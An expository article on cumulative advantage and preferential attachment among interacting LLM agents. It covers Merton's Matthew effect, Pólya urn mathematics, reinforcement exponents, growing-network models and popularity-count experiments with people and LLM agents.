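# Cumulative advantage and influence concentration among interacting AI agents

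## What cumulative advantage and influence mean for AI agents

Cumulative advantage is a feedback loop in which past gains make a person, an agent or an option more likely to gain more. Sociologists first described it among scientists. Researchers now look for it in groups of AI agents, which increasingly choose for themselves whom to consult, hire, believe or build on. When the feedback is strong, a few agents may gain most of the influence in a group, and they may not be the best ones.

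In an invented example, ten equally able agents share a task board that shows how many times each has been picked. Software assigns the first four jobs at random. Agent 7 happens to get two, and agents 2 and 5 get one each. This is ordinary luck, since the chance that some agent gets at least two of the four jobs is about one half. But the next agent that needs advice sees that agent 7 has the highest count and consults it, raising the count to 3. The agent after that has a stronger reason to do the same, although no agent has learned anything about who gives good advice.

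The agents discussed here are LLM agents, which are large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) set up with a prompt, and often with memory and tools, to act and exchange messages. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, sort these agents by their underlying model, its size and the system prompt, the standing instructions that give an agent its role. A multi-agent system is a set of agents in which the output of one becomes input for others. Influence is the extent to which one agent changes what other agents choose, believe or do. An agent can ask for advice and then ignore it, so being consulted is only a sign of influence. Most studies measure influence indirectly by counting things that are easier to observe, such as choices received or messages sent.

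### Origins in the study of science

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, or make the same discovery independently, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving to those who already have. He attributed it partly to scarce attention. A chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers needed cues such as the author's name, which guided between 15 and 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of what to read. Readers who expect a paper to be important also read it with more care and get more out of it, which partly confirms their expectation. Recognition also brings better facilities and better students, and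 Merton called this build-up of resources the "principle of cumulative advantage". An AI agent that has to pick a helper from a list of hundreds has much the same problem as the chemist, with too many options to examine closely.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled cumulative advantage mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his simplest case, all players start alike, and after n successes the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is one half at the start, two thirds after one success, and three quarters after two. A run ends at the first failure. Out of 1,000 identical players, about 500 never succeed, while about 10 reach 99 successes or more. Price treated a lack of success as a "non-event" that carries no penalty. Similarly, an agent on the task board that nobody consults keeps its count and falls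 behind only because other counts grow.

In networks, this process is called preferential attachment, where those with more connections are more likely to receive the next one. The reinforcement exponent, β, measures its strength. If an agent has received x choices so far, its chance of receiving the next one is proportional to x raised to the power β. At β = 1, an agent with 20 past choices is twice as likely to be chosen next as an agent with 10. At β = 2 it is four times as likely, and at β = 0 past choices make no difference. An early lead is an advantage in choices gained near the start, whether by merit or by luck. Urn and network models show how much its survival depends on β.

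### Ability, outcomes, feedback and entrenchment

A lopsided task board shows unequal outcomes, meaning that some agents receive more than others. It does not by itself show unequal ability, meaning that some agents do the work better than others. Outcomes can be unequal even among equally able agents and without any feedback, because when places are few, someone as good as the winners misses out. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has forty seats. He described people such as Descartes, Molière and Proust, who never held one, as occupants of the "41st chair".

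Cumulative advantage means that past gains raise the chance of later gains, while entrenchment means that a lead lasts even though equal or better agents are available. Either can occur without the other. Agent 7 may become popular through cumulative advantage, but if it gives poor advice and the others notice, its popularity may fall back towards what an independent judge would give it, which is called self-correction. A developer can also entrench an agent by writing its name into the program as the default helper, regardless of its record. The concern in much recent writing is that the two will occur together. For instance, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one form of "substrate capture" in which reputation attracts interactions, which bring more reputation, whatever the underlying quality.

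An agent's ability can also change. An agent with a memory may learn from the extra jobs that luck brought it, much as a recognised scientist gets a better laboratory. If so, agent 7 eventually becomes the best adviser on the board. An accurate test of ability would confirm this, but it would not show that any of the other nine could have ended up in its place.

Suppose an observer sees the board only once, after 1,000 jobs, and finds that agent 7 has received 400 of them. Agent 7 may have been better from the start. It may have been lucky early and then attracted more jobs because its count was high, or a single user may have sent it one large batch. A single snapshot cannot distinguish these histories or show whether the lead will last.

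Even a complete record of successes and failures may not show whether cumulative advantage or talent produced it. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, compare two processes that generate such records. One is an urn model with feedback and no talent. The urn starts with a black and a red ball, each ball drawn is returned with another of its colour, and black counts as success. The other process depends only on talent, with each individual having a fixed probability of success, p, drawn once at random between 0 and 1. In the urn, two successes in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Under fixed talent, the probability is the average of p² over the interval, which is also 1/3. The probabilities match for every sequence of every length, so no statistical test on the records can distinguish the two processes. Gelastopoulos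 and his co-authors also prove that for every talent model there is a model without talent that yields the same records, and that every feedback model has an equivalent talent model, provided the effect of talent may change over time.

Growing inequality is not a reliable sign of cumulative advantage either. In *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, Allison, Long and Krauze (1982) showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not by itself imply increasing inequality, but does if individuals differ in how fast their advantage builds up. Among the biochemists and chemists they followed, inequality in the number of publications grew over time, but inequality in citations to all of a scientist's earlier work did not.

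AI agents are convenient for studying cumulative advantage because a researcher can rerun an experiment from the start with the same agents, which records of past behavior don't allow. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let LLM agents choose among 48 unfamiliar songs, which the agents judged from titles and lyrics. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the population for each model and each way of showing the counts of earlier recommendations, and one further population that saw no counts. The copies differed from one another much more than two random halves of the population without counts did. This is hard to explain without feedback, because the copies would differ only by chance if the songs' appeal alone determined the choices.

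### Who or what has the advantage, and what "earlier" means

In that experiment, the songs gained the advantage. The agents exchanged no messages, and none gained anything from being early. Options (things to choose), claims (statements that others build on) and agents can each build up a lead, and a lead for one may or may not carry over to another.

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) report a case in which cumulative advantage seems to pass from claims to agents. They gave groups of 8 to 512 agents the same model, prompt and tools, and logged which intermediate results later steps built on. Claims that had already attracted activity attracted more, and agents whose claims attracted activity early stayed central afterwards. Because the agents had identical set-ups, a better model can't be the reason. Some claims may simply have deserved more follow-up,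 for instance because a large part of the task depended on them, and the warning about records applies here too.

The reverse effect, of a person's standing on how their claims are received, is hard to isolate because good scientists also write good papers. To separate the two, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, examined papers that scientists had published before they became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment in the United States. The papers were already in print, so the appointment could not have improved them. Their citations rose compared with a matched sample, but only slightly and briefly. The effect was larger where the quality of the article was uncertain. If LLM agents resemble scientists in this respect, which should not be assumed, reputation would matter most where the agent asking cannot check the answer.

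The word "earlier" is ambiguous in a similar way. An agent can enter the system before others and so have more time to collect choices. This matters in the networks that Zhang and Krishnamurthy simulate, which start with four agents and grow as new ones join. An agent can also answer first within a single exchange, so that the others read its answer before writing their own, though the effect may end with the conversation. Agent 7 was not early in either sense, since it joined at the same time as the other nine and happened to receive the first favourable choices. The songs also started together, with all 48 titles on the list from the outset. Hashemi and colleagues found that when counts were shown beside the titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its intrinsic appeal (its share of recommendations in the population without counts) in 12 of 13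 models, even with the titles in random order.

A damper, which is a rule meant to weaken cumulative advantage, can address one kind of earliness and miss another. For example, shuffling the order in which agents speak does not help an agent that joined late.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of choices, which is the number one agent or option received divided by the total. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to songs and call it market share. A related measure is the share held by the top tenth. Venkatesh and Cui use it for contributions to a joint task, and compare it with the 10 per cent that the top tenth would hold if all contributed equally.

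The Gini coefficient summarizes a whole distribution in one number, from 0 when all agents have equal shares to nearly 1 when one agent in a large group has everything. It is calculated from the gaps between every pair of agents. For example, if five agents have received 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of 20 choices, the leader is ahead of the others by 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the remaining gaps are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The sum of the gaps, 40, divided by the number of agents times the total number of choices, 5 × 20 = 100, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40. If one agent had received all 20 choices, the gaps would add up to 80 and the coefficient would be 0.80, the maximum for five agents. For 100 agents, the maximum is 0.99.

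Chance alone usually makes the Gini coefficient greater than zero. If the 20 choices fall on the five agents at random, the coefficient averages about 0.22, and with 200 choices it averages about 0.07, though the process is equally fair in both cases. Comparisons between short and long runs, or between small and large groups, therefore need care. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, used simulations to show a related bias in the Gini coefficient and other measures when the numbers of papers and citations change.

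Network centrality describes how prominent an agent is in the network of who communicates with whom, and there are many ways to measure it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy add up the text exchanged, the rounds of conversation and the reasoning effort spent, then compute each agent type's share of the total, separately for sending and receiving. They describe a type that sends much more than it receives as having high influence.

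None of these numbers shows whether influence is too concentrated. Whether a share is disproportionate depends on the standard used, and different standards can give opposite answers. The leader in the Gini example holds half of all choices, two and a half times an equal share. Suppose it answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and the other four agents answer 60 per cent. A share in proportion to accuracy would be 25 per cent, and the leader has twice that. But someone who only wants correct answers should always ask the most accurate agent, so by that standard half is too little, unless the leader is overloaded or the others know things it does not. Another standard is how the same agents choose when they see no counts. This isolates the effect of the feedback well, but it reflects the agents' own taste, which may be poor.

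The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure which agents are chosen most. It would still be 0.40 if the ten choices had gone to the weakest of the five agents. A concentration is capability-aligned when the more capable agents are at the centre, and capability-misaligned when the less capable ones are. Zhang and Krishnamurthy produced both in simulations with 100 agents. Strengthening preferential attachment made the group's answers more accurate in the aligned case, while weakening it made them more accurate in the misaligned case. They ranked the agents' capability by model size and version, which is a rough guide in tasks where each agent holds different evidence, because a small model may have the fact the others lack.

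## When an early lead lasts and when a better agent overtakes it

Whether agent 7 keeps its early lead on the task board depends on how strongly the other agents respond to its count, and on how good the alternatives are. A simple model puts both into one formula. The chance that the next choice goes to agent i is proportional to

q_i × n_i^β

where n_i is the number of choices agent i has received so far, β is the reinforcement exponent and q_i is the agent's quality. Dividing this weight by the sum of all the agents' weights gives the probability. Every agent starts with at least one credit (one past choice, real or notional), because with a count of zero it would have no weight and could never get a first choice.

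In this model, an agent's quality means only how attractive it is to the others when all counts are equal. If agent A has a quality of 1.5 and agent B has 1, and their counts match, A gets 60 per cent of the choices. The others may choose A because it gives better answers, or just because it describes itself confidently. Network researchers call the same quantity fitness. In *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, Bianconi and Barabási attribute the fast rise of some web pages to a combination of good content and marketing. So even where the model predicts that the "better" agent wins, the outcome is capability-aligned only if the agents can recognise ability.

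### Equal agents and the Pólya urn

With equal quality and β = 1, the model is the urn of black and red balls described earlier, known as the Pólya urn, with credits as the balls. Suppose A and B start with one credit each and four choices follow. The sequence A, A, B, A has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Any other order of three As and one B has the same probability, because the same numerators and denominators are multiplied in a different order. There are four such orders, so A gets three of the four choices with probability 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for zero, one, two and four choices. After n choices, all n + 1 possible totals for A are equally likely, and in the long run A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

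Within a single run, however, each agent's share settles, because each new choice shifts it less as the total number of choices grows. Two equally good agents may settle at 50–50 or at 90–10, and nothing in the process corrects the 90–10 split.

An early lead therefore matters a great deal. If A has 4 credits and B has 1, the probability that A's final share is below x is x⁴, so A finishes behind with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. If A has 40 credits and B has 10, the ratio is the same, but A's chance of finishing behind drops to about five in a million. A's final share averages 80 per cent in both cases, but it varies much less in the second, because each new credit changes the share less when there are already 50 credits than when there are 5.

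*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) extends the two-agent result to more agents, giving their long-run shares as a Dirichlet distribution. If ten equal agents start with one credit each, the eventual leader holds 29 per cent on average. In about one run in ten, some agent ends up with 40 per cent or more. Luck and proportional feedback therefore fairly often give one of ten identical agents 400 or more of 1,000 jobs.

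### Adding a difference in quality

Now let A be better than B, and write q for the ratio of their qualities and r for the ratio of their counts, A's divided by B's. The odds that the next choice goes to A rather than B are q × r^β. If these odds are higher than r, A is receiving more than its present share and r tends to rise. This happens when

q × r^(β−1) > 1.

At β = 1, r drops out and the condition becomes q > 1, so the better agent gains share however far behind it is. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that its share approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, whatever the starting counts. The other agents continue to be chosen for ever, but their combined share shrinks towards zero.

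The worse agent's share can shrink extremely slowly. Suppose B is 90 per cent as good as A. Whenever A's count grows by 1 per cent, B's grows by 0.9 per cent on average, so B's count rises as A's count to the power 0.9, and the ratio of B's count to A's falls as A's count to the power −0.1. Once A has nearly all the choices, its count is close to the total, t, so B's share falls as t to the power −0.1. B's share therefore halves each time t grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

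Overtaking takes even longer when the better agent starts behind. If B has 80 credits and A has 20, A's count must grow by a factor of 4¹⁰ to equal B's, which takes about 42 million choices. Chance in the early draws can easily make that figure ten times larger or smaller. If B were only half as good as A, A would catch up after about 640 choices. The theorem that the best agent always wins at β = 1 is correct, but when the quality gap is small, it matters little for a system that makes a few thousand choices.

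### Feedback stronger than proportional

Above β = 1, whether A gains or loses ground depends on its current share. At β = 2 with A 50 per cent better, the condition for gaining ground becomes 1.5 × r > 1, so A's count must be more than two thirds of B's, which means a share above 40 per cent. At 45 per cent, A receives 50 per cent of the next choices and its share rises. At 35 per cent, it receives 30 per cent and its share falls, although it is the better agent. Once its share is below 40 per cent, A tends to lose out for good.

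The tipping point depends on both β and q. For an agent 50 per cent better than its rival, the tipping point is a share of about 2 per cent when β = 1.1, 31 per cent when β = 1.5 and 45 per cent when β = 3. As β rises, quality matters less and the outcome depends more on which agent is ahead.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky use a mathematical device that helps explain why one agent takes over. Each agent has its own clock and waits a random time for each new credit, on average 1/(q_i × n_i^β), where q_i is its quality and n_i is its current number of credits. The order in which credits arrive has exactly the same probabilities as in the original model. At β = 2 and a quality of 1, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so the agent collects infinitely many credits in a finite time. The first agent to do this receives all the remaining credits, and the others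 stop at whatever count they have reached. At β = 1 the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity, so no agent ever shuts the others out.

The first few waits make up most of the total, so luck has a large effect. If A and B both start with one credit at β = 2, A's waits add up to 1.10 on average and B's to 1.64. B still finishes first in about 31 per cent of runs, even though A's starting share of 50 per cent is above the 40 per cent tipping point. That threshold is reliable only when the counts are large. If B leads by 4 credits to 1, A comes back to win in only about 3 per cent of runs.

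These contests can also take a long time to settle. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, studied when two agents are level for the last time. For β > 1 and unequal quality, they proved that the probability that the agents will tie again after t choices falls as t to the power 1 − β. At β = 1.2, halving that probability takes 32 times as many choices when quality is unequal, but less than three times as many when it is equal. A plausible reason for the slower decline is that in some runs the shares stay near the tipping point for a long time, with the worse agent ahead, before the better one passes it. Jiang and colleagues checked their formulas with 100,000 simulated runs of 10 million steps for each setting.

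A ranking that looks settled can also change later if agents differ in the feedback exponent β. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines runs in which the takeover comes late. In these runs, if the eventual winner's β is much larger than the loser's, the loser receives most of the choices until the winner suddenly takes all the rest. If the two exponents differ by exactly one, the contest looks balanced until the takeover.

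Programmers often turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which grows faster than any power. If a developer applies one to raw credit counts, a lead of two credits multiplies an agent's odds by about 7.4, whether the counts are 6 and 4 or 1,006 and 1,004. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under such a rule, fixed quality differences stop mattering once the counts are large, and the agent ahead at that point wins. In their example, three equal agents start with 6, 4 and 4 credits, and the probability that the leader receives all later choices is between 0.65 and 0.71.

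### Feedback weaker than proportional

Below β = 1, the condition works in the opposite way. The further ahead A is, the harder it is for A to extend its lead, and the ratio moves towards a single value. At β = 0.5 with A 50 per cent better, that value is 1.5² = 2.25, so A reaches a share of about 69 per cent whether it starts with 5 or 95 per cent of the credits. With equal quality, the early lead disappears.

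Without any feedback, A would get 60 per cent, so weak feedback helps the better agent. At β = 0.9 its eventual share is 98 per cent. Setting β just below 1 therefore rewards quality strongly, and the effect of luck eventually disappears, but the shares take a very long time to settle. The distance from the final share shrinks as t to the power −(1 − β). At β = 0.5 it halves with every fourfold increase in choices, but at β = 0.9 halving it takes a thousandfold increase.

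In the table, A and B are the only two agents, and A is at least as good as B.

| β | Quality | Long-run outcome | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | Shares even out | The gap halves with each fourfold increase in choices |
| 0.5 | A 50% better | Both keep a fixed share | A settles near 69% from any start |
| 1 | Equal | Shares settle at a random level | A leader with 4 credits to 1 finishes ahead with probability 0.94 |
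| 1 | B 90% as good as A | A's share approaches 100% | B's share halves with each 1,000-fold increase in choices |
| 2 | Equal | One agent takes nearly everything | A leader with 4 credits to 1 wins with probability 0.996 |
| 2 | A 50% better | One agent takes nearly everything | A tends to lose out below a 40% share; behind by 1 credit to 4, it wins with probability 0.03 |

In theory, β = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 produce completely different outcomes, but over a few thousand choices the outcomes look much alike. Among equal agents, the number of choices must grow about a thousandfold for a small lead to halve at β = 0.9 or double at β = 1.1. Until then, the lead looks like the permanent lead of a Pólya urn (β = 1).

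### Arthur's competing technologies

The best-known application of this model is to technology. As Gottfried and Grosskinsky recount, the economist Brian Arthur proposed a generalised Pólya urn for markets in which customers choose in turn between rival technologies. Each choice depends on how attractive the technology is in itself, how many earlier customers chose it, and personal taste, which the model treats as chance. Economists speak of lock-in when an early lead puts one technology so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up, even if they are better. In the model, lock-in requires β above 1, because at or below 1 a better rival always catches up eventually.

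Gottfried and Grosskinsky illustrate the feedback with electric cars. If many people buy them, a dense network of charging stations follows, which gives the next buyer a good reason to choose one too. High sales also pay for development and lower the cost of each car. Past purchases have made the cars more useful, so the sales count is more than a signal to later buyers.

LLM agents could show either kind of feedback. A high count may be only a signal, or it may reflect jobs that an agent with memory has learned from. The formula gives the same predictions for both, but the remedies differ. Resetting the count does little harm if it was only a signal, whereas replacing an experienced agent loses what it has learned.

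### When new agents keep arriving

The urn has a fixed set of agents, but in many systems new agents keep joining. In 1999, Barabási and Albert proposed what became the standard model of this case in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. A network starts with a few nodes, which here are agents. At each step, a new node joins and links to m existing nodes, choosing each with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. A link counts for both nodes it connects, so a new node starts with m links.

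After t steps there are about mt links, which have 2mt ends. A node with k links receives each of the m links added at the next step with probability k/(2mt), so it gains k/(2t) links per step on average. Its number of links therefore grows by about half a per cent when the network grows by 1 per cent, which makes it proportional to √(t/s), where s is the step at which the node arrived. On average, the 1st entrant has ten times as many links as the 100th, however large the network grows. All nodes are equally good in this model, so the difference comes entirely from arrival time and luck.

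The oldest node keeps its lead over any particular rival even as its share of all links shrinks. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, point out that this share falls towards zero as time to the power −1/2, because newcomers keep bringing links of their own. An agent can therefore stay at the top of a ranking while its share of all influence declines, so a study needs to report both ranks and shares to show this.

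Barabási and Albert also ran the model without preferential attachment, so each new node was equally likely to link to any existing node. Older nodes still had more time to collect links, but highly connected nodes became exponentially rare. An early start therefore produces large hubs only when preferential attachment amplifies it.

In 2000, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, solved the model for other values of β when each newcomer makes one link. Below β = 1, even the most popular node has few links, and its link count grows only as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. At β = 1, its link count grows as the square root of the size. Above 1, a single node receives almost all links. Above 2, the initial node may receive every link ever made, and their formula puts the chance of this at 27 per cent for β = 3. When all nodes are equally good,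 even an unlimited number of new arrivals does not break up such a monopoly.

The result for β = 1 is also fragile. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* shows that changing only the attractiveness of nodes with a single link alters how unequal the network becomes. For AI agents, this means the treatment of newcomers, such as a default rating for agents without a record, may matter as much as the treatment of established agents.

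### Better latecomers

Bianconi and Barabási's fitness model gives each node in a growing network a fitness, which represents its quality. A node's chance of receiving a new link is proportional to its fitness times the number of links it already has, which is the formula at the start of this section with β = 1. Its number of links then grows as (t / arrival time) to the power η/C, where η is its fitness and C is a constant that depends on how fitness varies among the nodes. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255, so a node with fitness 0.9 grows with an exponent of 0.72 and one with fitness 0.6 with an exponent of 0.48. The fitter node eventually overtakes the other, even if it arrived much later.

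Setting the two growth formulas equal shows when the later entrant catches up, and C cancels. If the 100th entrant is twice as fit as the 1st, it draws level when about 10,000 nodes have joined. If it is 50 per cent fitter, it draws level at a million nodes. If the 1st entrant is 90 per cent as fit as the 100th, catching up takes 10²⁰ nodes, which no real system will reach. As in the urn, an agent can in practice overcome a late start only if it is clearly better.

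There is some evidence of such overtaking among scientists. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) notes that some late-coming authors collect more citations than the first authors in their field, which attachment by past citations alone does not explain. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports that measured fitness in citation networks stayed constant over time and varied widely between papers. This fits the model, but these studies infer fitness from the links themselves, so it can include things other than merit, such as a paper's similarity to the work of those who cite it.

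Whether the winner's share also stays large depends on how quality is distributed. In their paper on condensation, Bianconi and Barabási distinguish three cases. With equal fitness, the first movers lead. With a moderate spread, the fitter nodes lead, but even the fittest node's share slowly falls to zero. If nodes near the highest possible fitness are rare enough, the fittest node keeps a fixed fraction of all links however large the network becomes. They give Microsoft's long dominance of operating systems as a possible example of this third case. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues later analysed the model rigorously in *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) and also found three phases, naming the third "innovation-pays-off". So at β = 1, one agent can hold a large share because it lacks good competitors, without the lock-in that stronger feedback produces.

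### What to measure in AI agents

To apply the model to AI agents, an experimenter needs β, the quality gap, the number of choices and the rate at which new agents arrive. Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that the strength of feedback can barely be measured in real systems and is usually hypothetical. It is easier to measure among AI agents, because an experimenter can decide what they see.

Suppose an LLM agent must pick one of two equally good helpers, whose displayed counts are 10 and 20. It would pick the one with 20 in 59 per cent of trials if β = 0.5, 67 per cent if β = 1 and 80 per cent if β = 2. An experimenter can vary the counts and plot the log odds of the agent picking one helper over the other against the log of the ratio of their counts. If the model holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope β. The line's height where the counts are equal shows how much better the agent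 perceives one helper to be than the other. Estimates of β for LLM agents, and a theorem on the equilibrium of LLM networks, are covered with the experiments on whom agents consult.

The experimenter should assign the counts, because past records may not separate popularity from quality. The experiment also needs many trials. With counts of 10 and 20, the agent picks the more popular helper 65 per cent of the time at β = 0.9 and 68 per cent at β = 1.1. A few dozen trials can't distinguish these rates, even though β = 0.9 leads to equal shares and β = 1.1 leads to a monopoly.

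The final pattern of links is a poor substitute for such a test. Krapivsky and colleagues found that the distributions for β between about 0.8 and 1 are hard to tell apart for nodes with up to 1,000 links. They compared their formulas with data on 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum was consistent both with β of about 0.86 and with a form of proportional feedback. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers still often take a scale-free network, one in which the number of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, as evidence of preferential attachment.

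Hiding the counts may not bring β down to zero. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, explains that preferential attachment also arises if a newcomer picks a node at random and then links to one of that node's neighbours. A node with 20 neighbours can be reached in 20 ways, compared with one way for a node with a single neighbour. An agent that asks a random colleague "whom do you consult?" and follows the answer will therefore favour popular agents without seeing a count. A test with displayed counts would not detect this, so researchers also need to observe how agents find one another.

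The perceived quality gap also needs checking against an independent test of ability. If LLM agents see little difference between a helper that is right 80 per cent of the time and one that is right 60 per cent, the perceived q is close to 1, and the better helper may take millions of choices to get ahead. If they prefer the worse helper because it sounds more certain, the model predicts that feedback will increase the error.

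Which predictions are relevant depends on the number of choices. If a team of agents makes 200 choices and then disbands, the outcome will mainly reflect luck in the early draws, unless β is well above 1 or the quality differences are large. In a permanent marketplace with millions of transactions, an early mistake may have time to be corrected at β = 1, or to become irreversible at β = 2. Results from short experiments therefore do not carry over directly to long-running systems. The formula changes if a system makes some of its choices at random or discounts old credit, as discussed in the sections on those dampers.

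How quickly an early leader loses share depends on both how often newcomers arrive and how much credit they start with. In Barabási and Albert's model, a newcomer brings as many credits as it gives to others, so the leader's share falls quickly. Suppose instead that one agent joins for every 100 choices and starts with a single credit. At β = 1 and equal quality, an established agent's count then grows as the number of arrivals to the power 100/101. The 1st entrant ends up with about 96 times as many choices as the 100th, compared with ten times in Barabási and Albert's model, and its share barely falls. A marketplace could therefore admit new agents regularly while the early leaders keep almost all of their share.

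## Visible popularity counts, tested on people and on LLM agents

Sociologists measured how strongly visible popularity counts affect people's choices long before anyone ran such tests on LLM agents. The counts changed what people chose, but the effect was seldom strong enough to keep a worse option in the lead permanently. In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the best known of these experiments with LLM agents, and most of the agents followed the counts more closely than people had.

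### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. The site sent a fifth of its visitors to an "independent" world that showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "influence" worlds, which also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. About 700 people passed through each influence world, and about 1,400 through the independent one.

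A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its quality, or appeal. The eight influence worlds are separate runs from the same starting conditions.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. The second time, visitors to the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, and the hits differed from one influence world to another. Hashemi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the download counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.153 with the grid and by 0.311 with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

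The comparison between the grid and the ranked list is weaker evidence than the comparison between worlds. The site assigned visitors to worlds at random, but the two experiments ran one after the other with different recruits. Salganik and colleagues report that 36 per cent of participants in the first experiment were female, against 74 per cent in the second, though they doubt that this difference had a substantial effect. The second experiment also changed both the layout and the order.

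In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found that popularity counts affected which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. The median visitor listened to just one song, so the choice of what to try severely limited what could be downloaded. If the same holds for a task board, a high count gets an agent trial jobs but does not change how others judge its work.

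### Random head starts

The early leads in Music Lab arose by themselves, but in field experiments published in 2014, the sociologists Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil gave early leads to recipients they chose at random. Healy (2014) explains in *Success breeds success up to a point* that runaway success can come from luck, bandwagon effects, or quality that is not immediately apparent. Because the choice was random, hidden quality could not explain why the recipients later did better on average. The table gives the results as University College London published them in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

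| Website | Head start | Later success | Without head start | With head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | Received a further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A positive rating | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia (top 1% of editors) | An award | Received another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | Twelve signatures | Received at least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

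Larger head starts added little. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt 2019), Kickstarter projects given four donations by the experimenters went on to receive 8.16 times as many donations as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one. If later donations had been proportional to the visible ones, the second figure would have been about four. A ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a reinforcement exponent β of about 0.47 (4^0.47 ≈ 1.91). Even this may be too high, because the difference between one and four donations was not statistically significant. The head starts also made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews with four initial ratings later received slightly fewer positive ratings than reviews with one.

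So going from nothing to something had the largest effect. If LLM agents respond as people do, an agent's first completed job or first good review in a marketplace of AI agents would be far more valuable than later ones.

A later replication of the petition experiment, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found that signing increased steadily, but only slightly, with the number of signatures the experimenters had added. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site. Comments given a random initial up-vote attracted more up-votes. A random initial down-vote also attracted more down-votes, but readers offset these with extra up-votes, leaving a net effect close to zero.

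### Why people usually undo a false start

A significant effect of counts does not mean that a worse option can stay ahead. Van de Rijt gives a condition for this. Suppose that A is the worse of two options, in the sense that fewer people would choose it without counts, but that A leads by accident. A can hold its lead indefinitely only if, at some point while it is ahead,

chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of past choices.

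If the chance that someone chooses an option is always lower than the option's current share, every new group of choosers pulls the share down. In his example, 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 per cent of the early choosers happened to choose it. If people go halfway between their own taste and the count, 55 per cent of the next group choose A. Once A's share has dropped to 75 per cent, only 45 per cent of the next group choose it. The share keeps falling towards 15 per cent, where it would have been without any counts.

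Van de Rijt checked this condition against earlier experiments, and people's responses consistently fell short of it. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s, participants heard everyone before them give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37 per cent repeated it. When one person disagreed with the others, only 9 per cent did. In a 2011 experiment with online petitions, showing more than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the share of people willing to sign from 62 to 67 per cent.

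In a laboratory game from 2007, players guessed which of two urns a ball came from after seeing the earlier guesses. When about 90 per cent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of players also guessed wrong. When about 64 per cent were wrong, 57 per cent of players guessed wrong. A line through these two points, plotted as log odds, has a slope of 0.57, a rough estimate of β. Like the Kickstarter figure, this is well below 1, and an early lead between equals fades when β is below 1.

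Asch's result also shows a weakness in the urn formula, which gives an option with a count of zero no chance of being chosen. People sometimes do choose such an option, and this helps a population recover from a bad start.

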